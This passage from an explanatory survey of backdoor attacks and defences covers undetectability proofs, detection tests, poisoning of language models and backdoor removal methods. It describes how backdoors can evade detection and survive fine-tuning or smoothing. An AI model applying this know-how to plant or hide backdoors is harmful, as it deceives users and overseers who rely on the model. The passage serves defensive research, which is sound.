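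In both cases, an efficient test that found the backdoor would also solve the hard problem. If the assumptions are true, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE must therefore fail on these networks. With enough random features, however, the backdoored weights contain enough evidence for a defender with unlimited computing power to tell them from clean ones.

Once an attacker uses one of the white-box backdoors, anyone who sees a single input with and without the trigger can apply the trigger to other inputs. With the black-box version, seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

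### A conjecture about modern networks

Modern image classifiers learn all their layers, so the white-box proofs don't cover them. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, tried to extend the idea to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that no practical test can detect their backdoors with suitable settings.

The earlier proof for ReLU networks requires weights drawn from a known normal distribution and a secret chosen at random. Trained weights follow an unknown distribution, and the secret in the new attack depends on what the network has learned, so a defender could estimate it. Eggen and colleagues argue that the backdoor still wouldn't stand out, because training already gives weights so much irregular structure.

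The experiments covered CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The average attack success rate ranged from 85% to 100% across the 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. Some of that success came from the triggers alone, which also fooled clean networks between 0% and 96% of the time. The backdoor sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images, from 94% to 89% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks and from 93% to 84% for a network that classified tissue samples. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

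Neural Cleanse identified none of the 16 backdoors. This only weakly supports the conjecture, because each backdoor was source-specific and the standard version of Neural Cleanse isn't designed for those. Eggen and colleagues didn't test MMBD, BARBIE or DFBScanner. They assume that the defender can't train clean networks for comparison, which excludes the consumer protection authority that Berta and colleagues imagine.

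According to Eggen and colleagues, another 2026 preprint does prove that backdoors can be undetectable in pre-trained image classifiers. But its proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, rather than with the original.

### Finding a triggered query instead of a backdoored model

A defender who screens queries has an advantage over one who tests a model, because a query may contain the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game. The attacker chooses a function f, and an input x\* is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a function f\* that gives a different output on x\* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and must say which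 pair it received.

Without limits on computing, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, learns from them to predict the query's label, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output on the query, the query is suspicious. Each sample must be small enough to avoid the inputs the backdoor alters but large enough to learn from. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, VC · ε is 0.001 and the defender can nearly always win. If it affects one input in a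 thousand, there may be no useful guarantee. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the result guarantees little for them unless the backdoor affects extremely few ordinary inputs.

Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense strategy works for the class of all functions that reasonably small circuits can compute, which includes neural networks. The proof only shows that some functions in the class are this hard to defend, so triggered queries may still be detectable in an ordinary ResNet. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can check a query in the time it takes to evaluate one tree.

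### Why the experiments and the proofs don't conflict

Le and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that creating an attack with perfect inseparability in embedding space "has proven infeasible". Their evidence is that TED++ detected the nine attacks they tested, which can't show that every future attack will be detectable.

An attacker also doesn't need perfect overlap. On Tiny ImageNet, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.79 against SSDT, the source-specific attack with varying triggers. If the scores followed the normal distributions used earlier to relate AUROC to detection rate, TED++ would detect only about 31% of triggered queries at a 5% false positive rate.

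How the backdoor gets into the network also matters. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned data can't cryptographically protect the backdoor from a defender with enough labelled examples. If training on those labels teaches a network when to activate the backdoor, a defender with as many similar examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's model followed an easily learned secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was hard to learn, both stayed at about chance (50%).

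However, the defender needs labelled examples with and without the trigger. Kaneko also tried to obtain them with PICCOLO, the gradient-based trigger search for text classifiers. This worked for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to appear together, but most runs failed with ten. The theorem also requires the training inputs to resemble those the attacker uses later, so it doesn't directly cover Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, whose triggers are weaker in training than in use.

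The main results differ in what the defender has and what they establish:

| Result | What the defender has | What it establishes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box undetectability | Weights and training data, but no triggered input | No efficient test can find the backdoor in certain one-hidden-layer networks | Proof under hardness assumptions |
| Game with a triggered query | The function and one query | No efficient test works for all functions in a very broad class | Proof under cryptographic assumptions |
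| Extension to ResNet-18 and vision transformers | Weights, but no clean networks | No practical test is expected to work | Conjecture and experiments |
| TED++ | A query's embeddings in every layer and a few clean inputs | One test detects nine existing attacks | Experiments |
| Backdoors from poisoned labels | The network and labelled examples of the trigger | A defender can learn any rule that the attacker could install this way | Proof and experiments |

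### Triggers that are also natural features

Screening training data has a limit that more computing power can't remove. In the earlier example, an attacker pasted hats onto pictures of cats. Another dataset could contain exactly the same pictures because its photographers liked cats in hats. A test must give the same result for both datasets, so it can't show whether there was an attacker.

Some triggers exist without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They also cite work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A defender may want to remove such shortcuts even if nobody planted them, but antlers are also useful evidence that a picture shows a deer, so deciding which features a network should use requires knowledge of the task.

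Since every defence needs some assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average performance on examples with φ when k of the training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed may improve recognition of that breed considerably, while adding one more picture with grass in it changes little. An effective trigger must have high strength at some value of k, because the attack fails with no poisoned examples and works with enough of them. Any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

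Estimating these strengths takes a lot of computation. For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the data. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of examples, or 20% in one case, and retrained. This brought accuracy on triggered pictures to between 83% and 85% for every attack, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. For one attack, accuracy on triggered pictures had been 20% without a defence and was still 20% after SPECTRE.

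The assumption failed at first for one of the eight attacks, which poisoned 5% of the data. Each random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, so the backdoor already worked and one more picture made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC for identifying poisoned pictures was 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could calculate these figures because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a defender would have to choose how much data to train on without that information.

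### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can still treat every network as if it had one. One option is to demand proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure correctly. Cryptographic methods can supply this proof, but they require considerably more work from the provider than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoors need control only over these numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) note that this approach suits customers who buy only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the provider also designs the training.

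A defender who trains the network can instead split the data, train a separate network on each part and use their most common prediction. Suppose 100 networks are each trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and 70 classify a test image as "dog" and 30 as "cat". Each altered training image can change at most one network's prediction, so 19 altered images can't change the result. But a network trained on 500 images is much less accurate than one trained on 50,000. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that such methods lose a lot of accuracy and protect against only a few poisoned examples.

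Continuing to train a finished network on clean data takes less compute than training a new one from scratch, but it may not remove the backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, using only one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Training a new network from scratch would still work.

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the network's outputs, so that two inputs less than a chosen distance σ apart get nearly the same result. This neutralises a trigger that moves the input by much less than σ. It takes only a fixed number of extra queries, but accuracy falls as σ grows. The proof that the loss stays small also requires the correct labels to change smoothly as the input changes.

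Even ordinary patches can be too large for smoothing. If a patch turns nine black pixels white, it changes 27 colour values by 1 each, which moves the picture by √27, or about 5.2. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.09 moves it about as far. Smoothing over that distance would blur many details that the network needs. An attacker who controls the network can also make it give the wrong answer throughout the region around a chosen input, so averaging over that region gives the same wrong answer.

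*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the network far from the suspicious input. The approach resembles an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results that wrap around at a fixed limit, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two answers. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result usually gives the correct sum.

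For networks that predict a number, Goldwasser and colleagues use a geometric version. The defender draws a line through the query and picks two points on it so that each point, taken alone, is a typical random input. The network is probably right about both, because it is accurate on most inputs. If the correct answers form a linear function, the two outputs determine what the answer at the query should be. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

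This removes any backdoor, even a cryptographically undetectable one, with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the size of the input. The defender only has to assume that the network is accurate on average, which a small labelled sample can confirm. The task must meet much stricter conditions, with correct answers close to a linear function and inputs spread evenly over a known region. Errors also grow with the number of input values. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the correct one for inputs with 100 values, the network must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

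A version for polynomials covers more complicated tasks, but its errors grow much faster as the polynomial's degree rises. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, the defender can rebuild an entire clean model, sometimes with less work than learning one from scratch. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for classifying photographs, where the correct label isn't close to any simple known function of the pixels.
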